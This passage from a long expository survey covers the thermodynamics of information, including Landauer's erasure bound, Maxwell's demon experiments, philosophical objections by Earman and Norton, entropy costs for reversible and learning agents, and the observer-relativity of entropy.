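W(measure) + W(erase) ≥ kT I.

For a perfect measurement of a fair bit, H and I are both ln 2. If the memory's states also have equal free energies, measurement can require no work and erasure requires at least kT ln 2, as Landauer and Bennett held. Other memories divide the work differently between measurement and erasure.

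In Sagawa and Ueda's example, the memory is a box containing one molecule. A partition divides it into a left part, which stands for 0 and takes up a fraction t of the volume, and a right part, which stands for 1. Let t be 4/5, with 0 and 1 equally likely. To erase the memory, the demon first moves the partition to the middle. This compresses the molecule if it is on the left and lets it expand if it is on the right, yielding 0.22 kT of work on average. The demon then removes the partition, which takes no work, and compresses the molecule into the left four-fifths of the box, which takes 0.22 kT, so the erasure requires no net work.

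The measurement now requires the work. The memory's molecule starts in the large compartment. If the result is 0, it can stay there, but if the result is 1, the demon must push it into a compartment a quarter of the size, which takes kT ln 4 of work. Since this happens half the time, the average work is kT ln 2.

| Share of the box that stands for 0 | Work to measure, in kT | Work to erase, in kT | Total, in kT |
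|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4/5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 9/10 | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.69 |

Erasing a record without work doesn't reduce total entropy. The record loses ln 2 nats, but the molecule that stores it has more room on average afterward, so its own entropy rises by exactly ln 2. The derivation of the Landauer bound above treated L and R as the memory's complete states, or at least as states with equal internal entropy. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) identifies this as the assumption behind the usual kT ln 2. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a supporting experiment in which a silica bead sits in an electrical trap with two unequal wells, and erasing the bit can take less than kT ln 2 of work.

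Measurement errors reduce the minimum total work. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, H is still 0.693 nats but I is only 0.368. Erasing a symmetric memory then takes at least 0.693 kT, but the measurement can yield up to 0.325 kT, so the two steps together require at least 0.368 kT. The demon still makes no net gain, because it can use the information to extract at most kT I, which is also 0.368 kT. Sagawa and Ueda proved their inequalities for classical systems, and for quantum systems under an additional assumption.

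### Turning information into work

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built a working demon of Szilard's type in Japan, which they describe in *Information heat engine*. They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass plate in a liquid so that the pair could rotate about the pin. Electric fields gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, rising by about 1.1 kT per turn with barriers of about 3 kT between the steps. Left alone, the beads jump randomly up and down and on average descend.

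Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and a computer measured the angle of the beads. If a random fluctuation had moved them into a chosen region, the computer shifted the wells so that the beads tended to settle a step higher. Otherwise it did nothing. With the shortest delay between measuring and switching, 1.1 milliseconds, the beads climbed. They were in the chosen region in 5.9 per cent of measurements, so each measurement supplied an average of 0.22 nats of information. The average gain in free energy, beyond the work done by the switching, was 0.062 kT per cycle, or 28 per cent of the limit kT I. When the delay was long, the information was out of date by the time the wells shifted, and the beads descended as they would without a demon.

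Toyabe and colleagues also checked a stronger relation. By the Jarzynski equality, the average of e^((ΔF−W)/kT) equals 1 for a system that starts in equilibrium and has no feedback. This equality constrains work and free energy as ⟨2^(−σ)⟩ = 1 constrains entropy production. With feedback, the average instead equals a number that measures how effectively the demon uses its information. The team obtained this number separately by running the process backwards, and it agreed with the average over a wide range of delays.

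The experiment tested how much energy can be gained from information, but not how much is needed to handle it. The camera and the computer used far more energy than the beads gained, and no one tried to find the minimum they needed. A test of Landauer's principle has to examine the memory instead.

### Measuring the cost of erasure

The first direct test came in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe it in full in *Information and thermodynamics*. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in a cell of water. A laser switching rapidly between two spots held the bead in one of two wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they weakened the laser until the barrier between the wells fell from over 8 kT to 2.2 kT, moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead towards 0, and then raised the barrier again. They knew where the bead started but did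 not use this knowledge, since they followed the same procedure in either case.

The average heat fell as the erasure became slower, and extrapolated to 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasure. But the group averaged the heat only over runs in which the drag succeeded, which were 95 to 99 per cent of those used for the fit. They also didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which they estimated from simulations to be about a tenth of the bound. Incomplete erasure has a lower minimum. In one series with an 80 per cent success rate, the heat averaged over all runs was 0.26 kT, well below kT ln 2 but above the 0.19 kT that theory requires for that success rate.

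Jun and colleagues avoided most of these problems with a feedback trap. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, and electrodes applied the force it would feel at that position in a chosen double well. This allowed a barrier of 13 kT and complete erasure. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the landscape. The particle then ended in either well with equal probability, so the procedure didn't reduce the number of possible states. The work for slow cycles extrapolated to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, close to the expected zero. Since the two procedures were otherwise similar, the difference in work is good evidence that the work is needed to merge the two states rather than to move the particle.

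The most precise of these tests is by Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), whose paper is also called *Information and thermodynamics*. They replaced the bead with a tiny cantilever that vibrates in air at 1,270 hertz, and used a fast feedback loop to hold it in a double well. The cantilever settles within a few milliseconds, so they could repeat the erasure 2,000 times at each speed. In the slowest series, all 2,000 runs ended in the correct well. Merging the wells took 0.702 ± 0.006 kT of work, and moving the merged well back took no measurable work, with an error of 0.008 kT. Erasures that lasted a tenth of a second took only 10 per cent more work than the bound.

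| Experiment | Memory | Cost of very slow erasure, in kT (bound: 0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | bead in a laser trap | 0.72, with errors of ±0.15 on single points |
| Jun and colleagues | particle in a feedback trap | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| Dago and colleagues | vibrating cantilever | 0.695 ± 0.012 |

These groups calculated work and heat from the recorded path of the bead or cantilever and the forces on it, rather than measuring the heat with a thermometer. The calculation deliberately leaves out the lasers, cameras and computers. The figures therefore cover only what the memory exchanges with its surroundings, and they can't rule out that some other device would do better. Individual runs often release less than kT ln 2 of heat, and some absorb heat from the bath. Whether such runs violate the second law depends on which version of it is meant. Robertson (2023) argues in *More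 on the demons of thermodynamics* that the version in which entropy never decreases surely has exceptions, but that these needn't violate the version that rules out engines more efficient than Carnot's ideal one.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) extended the cantilever tests to very short times in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*. They found that slow erasure takes the work set by the bound plus an excess inversely proportional to the duration. But if erasure takes less than about two milliseconds, the cantilever has no time to pass heat to the air. Compressing the memory into half its volume then doubles its temperature, and even an ideal procedure takes kT of work instead of 0.693 kT. Procedures designed by a neural network kept the work and the failure rate low at speeds where the simple procedure failed completely. *Approaching Landauer's limit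 in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) reports very low energies for a magnetic vortex driven back and forth by a periodic force, but explains that this motion isn't erasure in Landauer's sense. With the settings needed for an actual memory, the energy is above the bound but of the same order of magnitude.

### An erasure below the bound

The energy needed to erase a bit depends on where one draws the boundary of the memory, as a recent experiment shows. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit stored in a cantilever using about 0.54 kT of energy on average, 22 per cent less than kT ln 2. They changed only the feedback loop that creates the two wells. Normally the loop switches wells when the cantilever crosses the midpoint. In the modified version, it switches only after the cantilever has moved slightly past the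 midpoint, in either direction.

Each late switch removes a little energy from the cantilever, which becomes colder than the surrounding air. Erasing a colder memory takes less energy. Early switching warmed the cantilever instead, and the energy needed rose to about 0.9 kT.

To switch late, the loop must store which well the cantilever came from. That bit is part of the memory, but the calculation of work leaves it out. Dago and Bellon illustrate this with a hypothetical, very long delay. The cantilever would never leave its original well while the two wells approached each other, so the measured work would be zero. The information would remain in the feedback loop until the experimenters replaced the two wells with one, and erasing it there would require exactly kT ln 2 of energy. The loop acts as a small Maxwell's demon, and the second law holds when the calculation includes the loop.

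### Earman and Norton's dilemma

Dago and Bellon treat the second law as given and look for the missing cost. The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton object to using this reasoning to defend the law. In the second part of *Exorcist XIV*, Earman and Norton (1999) pose a dilemma for anyone who uses information to rule out Maxwell's demon. They can assume that the demon and the gas together obey the second law, but then the demon fails by assumption and information adds nothing to the argument. Otherwise, they need a separate, independently supported principle about the cost of information. *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* calls this choice "sound vs. profound".

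Norton later argued that typical analyses take the first option without admitting it. They assume the whole system has the standard thermal properties that guarantee the second law, then work backwards to the entropy that processing information must produce. His summary page *Maxwell demon* calls the accepted explanation either question-begging or groundless.

The derivation of the Landauer bound above assumes reversible dynamics, a bath that starts in equilibrium, and no initial correlations between bath and memory, but not the second law. Robertson similarly says that the principle holds for all dynamics that preserve phase-space volume, whether classical or quantum. The derivation's premises answer the charge of strict circularity, but they also rule out the demon directly. Suppose that at the end of a cycle everything except the bath, including the demon, has the same entropy and energy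 as at the start. By the accounting identity, the bath's entropy can't have fallen, so its average energy can't have fallen either, and the engine has extracted no net work. This proof makes no use of measurement, memory or bits. Earman and Norton are therefore right that information isn't needed to show that the demon must fail, though it does explain where a particular demon loses its gains.

Bennett largely accepts this objection, conceding that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He defends it as a teaching tool because it corrects the belief, once held by von Neumann, Gabor and Brillouin, that every elementary act of processing information dissipates about kT of energy. It also shows exactly why the demon can't work, for people who aren't satisfied to learn that it would break the second law.

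Earman and Norton also offered a counterexample, a demon that appears to reset its memory without dissipating heat. Its memory starts at L. If the molecule is on the right, the memory changes to R, and the demon runs a program that extracts work and then changes R back to L. This program runs only when the memory contains R, so the last step acts on a known bit and is reversible. If the molecule is on the left, a second program extracts the work and leaves the memory at L. In both cases the memory ends at L, and the demon seems never to have erased anything.

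Bennett answers that each program is reversible separately but the combination isn't. Both programs end by returning to the first instruction of the cycle, and after that return the demon's state no longer shows which program it has been running. Two possible states have merged into one, which the dynamics allow only if the difference between them passes to the environment. The demon therefore dissipates kT ln 2 at this step, even though neither program has an explicit erase instruction.

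*Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) defends Bennett on other grounds. Demons can be arbitrarily complicated, but Bennett's argument implies that none of them can break the second law unless the erasure of a single bit does. Erasure is a much simpler process, which physicists can examine with ordinary classical or quantum mechanics. If something so simple broke the law, we would expect to see violations everywhere. However, this argument covers only demons that keep records. *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* analyses a version of Szilard's engine, suggested by Karl Popper's work, in which heat apparently lifts a weight without any demon to make a measurement. This device has no obvious record to erase, so we have to study its mechanics to find out where it fails.

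### Norton's objection from fluctuations

In *All Shook Up*, Norton (2013) prefers an older explanation, Marian Smoluchowski's argument of 1912, which he calls the most successful one against the demon. A machine small enough to handle single molecules is itself subject to thermal motion, which would probably disrupt it. For example, a trapdoor light enough for a molecule to push open would also swing open by itself. Earman and Norton raised the same problem for the devices Bennett had proposed for reversible measurement, which they expected to rock about uncontrollably.

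Norton (2013) generalized this in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*. A thermodynamically reversible process keeps the driving forces almost exactly in balance at every stage. This works for a large piston, but at the scale of molecules, fluctuations overwhelm such small imbalances, so the process wanders back and forth and doesn't reliably finish. We can use equilibrium probabilities to estimate the drop in free energy needed to finish reliably. If the final state has a free energy lower than the initial state by E, the system is e^(E/kT) times as likely to be in the final state. Odds of 20 to 1 require a drop of kT ln 20, or about 3 kT, which is more than four times the Landauer bound. If every step requires a drop this large, the difference between erasing and other operations hardly matters.

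Bennett's models suggest that not every step of a computation must dissipate some minimum amount of energy. In his "Brownian computer", the parts drift randomly forwards and backwards along a chain of reversible steps under a weak driving force, and the energy dissipated per step tends to zero as the machine runs more slowly. Suppose a computation has 1,000 intermediate states of equal free energy and a single drop at the end. For odds of 20 to 1 that it has finished, the drop must be kT ln 20,000, or about 9.9 kT, which is 0.01 kT per step. However, the machine is slow, because drifting at random through 1,000 steps takes on the order of a million moves.

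*Going Round in Circles* traces how the argument continued in the journals. Norton claimed in 2005 that nobody had proved Landauer's principle. A group of philosophers and physicists then offered a new proof, which Norton rejected and two of his opponents defended. In 2021 Wayne Myrvold published another proof, which takes fluctuations into account, according to its title. Myrvold and Norton cite this proof in a joint note, alongside Norton's papers.

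Norton's result and Landauer's bound can both be correct, since a lower limit on heat holds even if no complete device reaches it. The erasure experiments come within about 1 per cent of the bound, but only because the reported heat excludes the machinery that controls the memory. That machinery is large and dissipates far more than kT, which allows it to move the wells on schedule despite the thermal noise.

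## What an agent that keeps running must pay

The Landauer bound sets the minimum heat released by clearing a bit of memory once. An agent with finite memory that measures and acts for years must repeatedly make room for new records. Leighton and colleagues proved that holding a noisy system steady requires new information at a minimum rate, so the agent can't stop measuring. The net energy it uses over time therefore depends on how fast it must get rid of entropy and whether it can recover any of the energy.

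An agent that starts with m blank bits of memory and absorbs d bits of entropy from its surroundings in each round fills its memory after m/d rounds. It can still use up its existing correlations with the outside world, but it has no blank memory in which to record new ones. Once these correlations run out, any entropy the agent removes from one part of the world has to go into another part that has room for it.

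The agent can get such room by swapping its full memory for blank memory from elsewhere. It can also use fuel, if there is a colder place to release the heat. When one joule of heat leaves a source at 600 K and ends up in surroundings at 300 K, the source loses 1/600 J/K of entropy and the surroundings gain 1/300 J/K. The net gain of 1/600 J/K, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ bits, is the most entropy the agent can remove from anything else in the process. If the source and the surroundings have the same temperature, the net gain is zero, however much energy the source contains. On most accounts, both blank memory and usable fuel exist only because the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

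### Starvation

Ebtekar and Hutter model such an agent without energy or heat. Its memory holds 20 characters of 6 bits each, and its fuel is compressible data. In one cycle, the agent clears a stretch of its environment by swapping blank characters into it, copies its genome there, swaps the accumulated waste for fresh fuel, and compresses the fuel.

| Step | Waste or residue in memory | Fuel in memory | Blank characters |
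|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Clear 12 characters of the environment | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the waste for fuel | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Compress the fuel | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Every step is reversible. The 12 random characters that the genome replaced, and five older ones, are now in the environment where the fuel used to be.

If the new string is incompressible, the compression program may make it slightly longer and use up blank characters. An agent that runs out of them has, in Ebtekar and Hutter's words, "starved to death". A physical agent in this position could still make one-to-one moves. But repair maps many damaged states to a few working ones, so the agent couldn't correct errors in its memory or repair its body, and ordinary noise would gradually destroy it.

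Preparing blank memory takes energy, which is easy to overlook. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi give the example of an agent that receives a blank register of n bits and copies n bits of data into it. By copying slowly enough, the agent can release as little heat as we like. If we leave out the energy needed to prepare the register, the agent therefore seems to learn any number of bits per joule.

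### Hanson's reversible agents

Reversible hardware can avoid generating much of this entropy. A reversible computer works out an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards, which undoes its intermediate results without erasing them. This suits a machine that receives a problem and returns a solution, but an agent that keeps running has no final answer after which it can undo everything. Hanson's 1992 paper identifies four ways such an agent would still generate entropy.

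The first comes from goals. Hanson imagines a robot in a maze with fixed walls, which it detects with four sensing rods. It is looking for food, which is blank tape for its unwanted bits, and is certain that the maze contains some. It records every measurement on the way, eats, and then retraces its path, undoing each measurement where it made it. It returns to the start knowing that it has eaten but not where, and the search has no entropy cost. To remember where it ate, it must use memory to store the location. A robot that leaves the maze for good must keep or erase at least part of its directions to the exit, because it can't go back to undo them. In general, a goal has an entropy cost if it requires a lower-entropy state than the starting one, or if the outcome preserves information about what the agent found along the way.

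Running indefinitely also produces entropy. Bennett showed how to simulate an ordinary computer reversibly in nested stages, clearing intermediate results along the way. With n levels of nesting and k stages at each level, the method covers kⁿ cycles. Its memory needs still grow without limit as the computation gets longer, so Hanson's agent works in "grand periods" of kⁿ cycles and erases one register of S bits in each. If the agent first compresses the register to a fraction q of its length, the erasure wastes qS/kⁿ bits per cycle. Friction in the agent's 2n computing units adds another 2neS bits per cycle if each unit wastes eS.

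Nearby agents can exchange messages while producing little entropy. The receiver uses a message, reverses the computation that depended on it, and lets the sender take the message back. If the message is in transit for longer than a grand period, one of the two agents has to produce entropy for the exchange. Unpredictable drift between their clocks may add a few more bits.

### Why observation looks like the largest cost

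If the maze walls move unpredictably, the robot may come back to undo a measurement and find the wall gone. It then can't use the wall to clear the record. By Hanson's rule, an agent must raise entropy elsewhere to erase whatever part of its remembered past it couldn't infer from what it can observe now.

For example, suppose one wall is equally likely to be open or closed and switches at random once an hour on average. After t hours, the probability that it differs from the robot's record is (1 − e^(−2t))/2. The robot can compare the record with the wall, which leaves a 0 in memory if they match and a 1 if they don't. To reset this bit, the robot must export at least the bit's entropy to its surroundings.

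| Delay before undoing the measurement | Probability that the wall differs | Entropy left in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.6 per cent | 0.12 bits |
| 10 minutes | 14 per cent | 0.59 bits |
| 1 hour | 43 per cent | 0.99 bits |

Hanson therefore recommends quickly turning large amounts of short-lived data into a few lasting features. When the robot backs out of a dead end, it can undo its measurements immediately and keep only a tag at the entrance. The tag stays correct for longer than the measurements would, because walls may move inside a dead end without opening a way through. *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation* (2025) also points out that the work needed for erasure depends on the entropy of what the agent stores, which can be less than that of the raw measurement. Updating the memory needn't itself require work. According to *Time-ordered free energy in correlated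 quantum systems* (2026), a reversible operation can update the memory without extra blank memory if, for each measurement result, it maps distinct memory states to distinct memory states.

If the robot's sensors deliver fS bits of features per cycle, and a fraction c of these change within a grand period, the waste is cfS bits per cycle. Suppose a register has a million bits, k is 4, n is 5, q is 1/2 and e is 1/20,000, so that a grand period lasts 1,024 cycles.

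| Source of waste | Formula | Bits per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one register per grand period | qS/kⁿ | 488 |
| Friction | 2neS | 500 |
| Changed features, with f = 5 per cent and c = 10 per cent | cfS | 5,000 |

A designer can reduce the first cost by lengthening the grand period and the second by running the hardware more slowly. But both give the world more time to change, which increases c. A longer period also requires more storage, because the agent must keep its features until it has reversed the computations that used them. In the example, these features already take up 51 million bits, compared with 20 million for the rest of the computation. This is why Hanson suspects that observation is the dominant cost, though his survey is preliminary and he calls for a more careful analysis.

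### Entropy moved and entropy produced

Ebtekar and Hutter provide a more general account of why a changing world is expensive. They divide the heat Q that an agent releases at temperature T into two parts. In terms of Shannon entropy, with the agent's memory A and entropy production σ both in bits,

Q/(kT ln 2) = −ΔH(A) + σ.

The first part is entropy that has moved out of the memory, and the agent can recover it. A memory can cool a heat bath by taking up random bits from it, and warm the bath by releasing them. The second part is new entropy, which nothing can reverse.

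| Event | Change in H(A) | Entropy produced | Heat released, in units of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory takes a random bit from the bath reversibly | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Memory fills with a random bit in an uncontrolled way | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory releases the bit into the bath reversibly | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If a memory bit absorbs kT ln 2 of heat from its surroundings as it becomes random, clearing it returns that heat and the net release is zero. If the bit becomes random without absorbing heat, clearing it releases a net kT ln 2. That heat appears only when the memory is cleared, but the loss happened earlier, when the bit became random.

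A finite memory can't gain or lose entropy forever, so in the long run the changes in H(A) cancel. An agent's long-run energy use is therefore kT ln 2 times the number of bits of entropy it produces. Ebtekar and Hutter warn against estimating this energy use from the energy needed for erasures alone. In their example, a memory repeatedly replaces its contents with a new random value. Each step destroys the old value, but the entropy stays the same and the process needs no heat bath.

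Discarding a correlation is one way to produce entropy. If an agent's memory A and an object S don't interact, the entropy that they produce is

σ = ΔH(A) + ΔH(S) − ΔI(A;S).

Apart from small fluctuations, neither H(A) nor H(S) can fall for an isolated system, and I(A;S) can't rise without an interaction. Each of the three terms therefore adds to the entropy produced or leaves it unchanged, and each lost bit of mutual information adds one bit. In the maze, the information that the record carries about the wall falls by 0.12 bits in one minute, which is exactly the entropy left after the robot tries to undo the measurement. Overwriting the record while the wall is still in place would produce a full bit of entropy, whereas the robot could have cleared it without producing any by going back to the wall.

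Records can also be correlated with each other. *An Informational Route to Negative Mobility* (2026) considers a controller that uses a fresh memory element for every measurement and erases each one separately. As the time between measurements shrinks, the minimum power for erasure grows without limit, while the mechanical output stays finite. But this minimum applies only to that design. If successive readings of a fair bit agree 99 per cent of the time, each reading has 1 bit of entropy by itself but only 0.08 bits given the previous one, so a controller that compares the two before erasing needs to remove only 0.08 bits. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) notes that an agent that can predict a measurement result with certainty doesn't have to dissipate anything to erase it.

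### Ordering bricks and freezing water

Suppose a worker arranges 1,000 distinct bricks, initially in random order, into one prescribed order. There are 1,000! possible orders, so arranging the bricks removes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500, bits of entropy. At 300 K, moving this entropy into the surroundings releases at least 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J of heat. If each brick weighs 2 kilograms, lifting them all by one metre takes about 20,000 J, nearly 10²¹ times that minimum, and the worker's body uses even more energy.

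The number of bits depends on how specific the target is. Ebtekar and Hutter suggest estimating the entropy of a bookshelf by counting the arrangements that fit how its books are sorted. By this count, sorting the bricks into ten labelled groups of a hundred, in any order within each group, removes only about 3,300 bits.

Freezing a kilogram of water at 0 °C is very different. The water gives off about 334 kJ of heat at 273 K, so its entropy falls by about 1,220 J/K, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ bits. A freezer that does work W releases 334 kJ + W into a room at 300 K. The room must gain at least as much entropy as the water loses:

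(334 kJ + W)/300 K ≥ 1,220 J/K.

W is therefore at least 33 kJ, enough to lift a one-tonne car more than three metres. Multiplying the number of bits by kT ln 2 gives about 367 kJ instead, which is the minimum heat that the room receives. Most of that heat comes from the water.

The bound is negligible for the bricks because their order involves only 1,000 objects. Freezing a kilogram of water removes nearly four bits from each of more than 10²⁵ molecules.

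### When other costs dominate

Switching operations in 2014 computers still used over a thousand times the energy of the Landauer bound, although Hanson had expected the average loss per logic operation to fall below one bit by 2015. Part of the waste comes from sudden voltage changes, which produce heat. Ice River, a test chip made by the startup Vaire Computing, uses reversible logic and changes its voltages gradually. It used about 30 per cent less energy than a conventional chip for the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. The test took place in August 2025, according to TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. A 30 per cent saving still leaves most of the gap between conventional chips and the Landauer bound.

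Cooling the hardware doesn't save energy overall. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports that the superconducting memory bit mentioned earlier runs at about five times the limit for its operating temperature of −269 °C. Even an ideal refrigerator would need about 70 J of work to move each joule of heat from there into a room at 300 K. Including that work brings the total to about five times the room-temperature limit, the same as for an equally efficient device at room temperature.

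A living cell may be limited by the number of molecules it can count. In *Energetic costs of reaching the physical limits of sensing*, Alonso, Kirkegaard and Endres (2026) reanalysed data on *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls up chemical gradients. They estimate that it absorbs only 0.25 per cent of the molecules that diffusion could bring to it, or about 810 in four seconds at the highest concentration tested. Even if registering each molecule produces 1,000k of entropy, registering all 810 takes only about 50,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, which is at most about 1 per cent of what the cell uses for sensing. Because molecules arrive at random, the cell's estimate of the gradient is uncertain, with a squared error inversely proportional to the number absorbed. If the concentration difference across the cell halves, the cell must absorb about four times as many molecules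 to move as accurately.

### Sensing, steering and moving

An agent that moves has to divide its energy among several tasks. *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle* (Cocconi, Mahault and Piro, 2026) calculates this division for a simple model. A particle swims at constant speed in two dimensions while noise turns its heading. An internal sensor gives a noisy measurement of the direction the particle should take from its current position, and a steering mechanism turns the heading towards the measured direction.

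The unit of time is roughly how long the heading takes to become random, and the unit of length is how far the particle swims in that time. In the main numerical examples, movement produces 10 nats of entropy per unit time, however well the particle steers. When the sensor responds very quickly, sensing produces exactly one nat of entropy for each nat of information that flows into the sensor.

If the particle has to stay near a single point and steers weakly, the most efficient strategy divides the remaining dissipation equally between sensing and steering. By the team's formula, staying within a typical distance of 12 units requires about 0.33 nats per unit time in addition to the 10 for movement, and staying within 6 units requires about 0.65. Halving the distance doubles the extra dissipation. *Dissipation-accuracy tradeoffs in autonomous control of smart active matter* (Cocconi, Mahault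 and Piro, 2024) describes an earlier model without a separate sensor, in which halving the distance quadruples the extra dissipation. Including the sensor therefore matters most when the required precision is low.

When the target is a single point, a precise sensor produces a lot of entropy even if the particle hardly uses it, because the correct direction changes abruptly near the point. With a typical error of 6 degrees, sensing produces about 44 nats per unit time in the limit of very weak steering, more than four times as much as movement. If the target is a disc of fixed size, inside which the sensor switches off, the formulas give an entropy production from sensing that tends to zero as steering weakens. The particle then spends nearly all its time far from the target, where the correct direction hardly changes.

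The model also gives the particle its steering rule from the start. Cocconi and colleagues acknowledge that learning the rule would require additional dissipation.

### A combined information budget

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes a single budget that covers both learning and control:

I(learning) + I(control) ≲ Σ/(k ln 2) ≈ Q/(kT ln 2).

I(learning) is the number of new bits the agent stores about the environment, and I(control) is the number of bits by which its actions determine later outcomes. Σ is the total entropy production in J/K, and Q is the heat released. At 300 K, one joule of heat would allow about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of learning and control combined.

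The budget assumes that agent and environment return to the same probability distributions after each episode, and that no uncounted free energy enters. Even under these assumptions, Takahashi and Hayashi offer it as a "conceptual yardstick" rather than a universal law. The learning limit follows from an inequality that Goldt and Seifert derived for a learner driven by a stream of data, under specific assumptions about the learner's dynamics. The control limit has weaker support, because Takahashi and Hayashi argue only that kT ln 2 per bit is a natural scale, up to constant factors.

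The paper also doesn't derive the sum, which could count the same information twice. In the toy house, the crew learns 3 bits, uses them to remove 3 bits of entropy from the house, then clears its memory by releasing 3 bits into the surroundings. If the entropy removed from the house counts as control, the left side of the budget is 6 bits, but the heat released corresponds to only 3. The paper's own measure of control is different, so this isn't a direct counterexample, but a proof would have to rule out such double counting.

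Takahashi and Hayashi also calculate an efficiency for two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model uses 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test text, which saves about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. They estimate that training it took 4.4 × 10⁹ J more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. This is more than 10²¹ times smaller than the Landauer figure, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing. A test text twice as long would double the efficiency with the same models and training energy.

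A further criticism is that a count of bits doesn't show whether they are useful. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) compares an agent that learns which of two actions is right with one that memorizes an irrelevant bit. Each stores one bit and is assumed to dissipate 16 kT ln 2 in training, but only the first performs better than chance. Djordjevic also cites an inequality by Still and colleagues, under which a system driven by its environment dissipates at least kT for every nat of stored information that doesn't help predict what comes next.

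## Whether entropy depends on who describes the system

If information helps an agent steer a system, two agents with different information can get different results from the same glass of water. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, claimed that a glass of hot water is at absolute zero for anyone who knows the position and momentum of every particle in it. Many readers doubted this, and *Entropy and Temperature* defends the claim and attributes their doubts to a misunderstanding of temperature. But a thermometer in the water would still read 72 °C, and the water would still scald a finger.

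The two sides are talking about different quantities. A thermometer reading depends on the energy that molecules transfer when they strike the thermometer, and what anyone knows about the molecules doesn't change that energy. Uncertainty is the entropy H of the probability distribution that a person assigns to a system's microstates. A 250-gram glass of water at 72 °C has a thermodynamic entropy of about 1,120 J/K, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ bits, but H is zero for someone who knows every molecule's state.

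The work an agent can extract from a system depends on what it knows and what it can control. Suppose the glass stands in a sauna that is also at 72 °C. An ordinary engine can't get any work from the water because it needs a temperature difference. An agent that knows the microstate and can act on single molecules could get up to 390 kJ (the temperature times the entropy), enough to lift a one-tonne car 40 metres. But its memory would have to hold 1.2 × 10²⁶ bits, which would fill about 15 trillion one-terabyte drives. Afterwards those bits would no longer describe the water, and erasing them would take at least 390 kJ of work, which would be released into the sauna as heat.

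The atoms in a spinning flywheel may have a lot of kinetic energy, but they move together in a known way, so an engineer can turn nearly all of that energy into work. Hot water would be like a very complicated flywheel to someone who knew every molecule's motion.

Hot water whose exact microstate is known is at absolute zero in a precise sense, even though a thermometer would still show it as hot. In *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, Wallace (2023) assigns a system the temperature of the equilibrium distribution into which a controller could reversibly transform it. If the controller knows the exact microstate, that distribution is the lowest-energy state, whose temperature is zero.

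### Entropy as a state of knowledge

Jaynes (1965) argued in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* that entropy belongs to a thermodynamic system, meaning a physical system together with the quantities an experimenter has chosen to work with, and not to the physical system alone. One experimenter may describe a crystal of Rochelle salt by its temperature and pressure, and another by its temperature, strain and electric polarization. They get different entropy functions for the same crystal, and neither is the true one.

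On this view, the second law is a condition for a process to be reproducible. Suppose an experimenter's settings leave eight microstates possible. Reversible dynamics turns these into eight distinct microstates, so the experiment can't reliably end in a macrostate that contains only four. In general, the final macrostate must have at least as much volume as the range of microstates the preparation allows. Jaynes describes this range as both the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and the limit of their control over it.

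Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, shows that the choice of description can affect how much work is available. In his example, argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element, whifnium. A partition divides a box at 300 K, with half a mole of A1 in one half and half a mole of A2 in the other. If someone removes the partition, a physicist today would say that argon has mixed with argon and the entropy hasn't changed, but a physicist who has whifnium would say that it has risen by 5.8 J/K, or one bit per atom.

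The second physicist can put this entropy to use. A2 passes through a whifnium piston but A1 doesn't, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands to fill the box, doing 0.86 kJ of work. With a second piston that lets only A1 through, A2 does another 0.86 kJ. To someone who can't tell the two kinds apart, the second law appears to have failed, because the argon is the same before and after, yet 1.7 kJ of heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work. Jaynes therefore limits the law to what experimenters can reproducibly achieve with the variables they have chosen, and advises anyone who sees a violation to look for a variable they have missed.

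Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* reports that many physicists now accept that entropy is relative to an observer. Anthony Aguirre and collaborators have defined an "observational entropy", which starts from the properties an observer can access and treats all microstates with the same properties as equally likely. The article quotes the philosopher Kenneth Denbigh, who warned in 1985 that such views "would tend to undermine the objectivity of the scientific enterprise". Jaynes's answer to this worry was that a quantity can be objective and still depend on what someone knows, just as the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact that depends on what they know about fish.

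### What finer control can and cannot do

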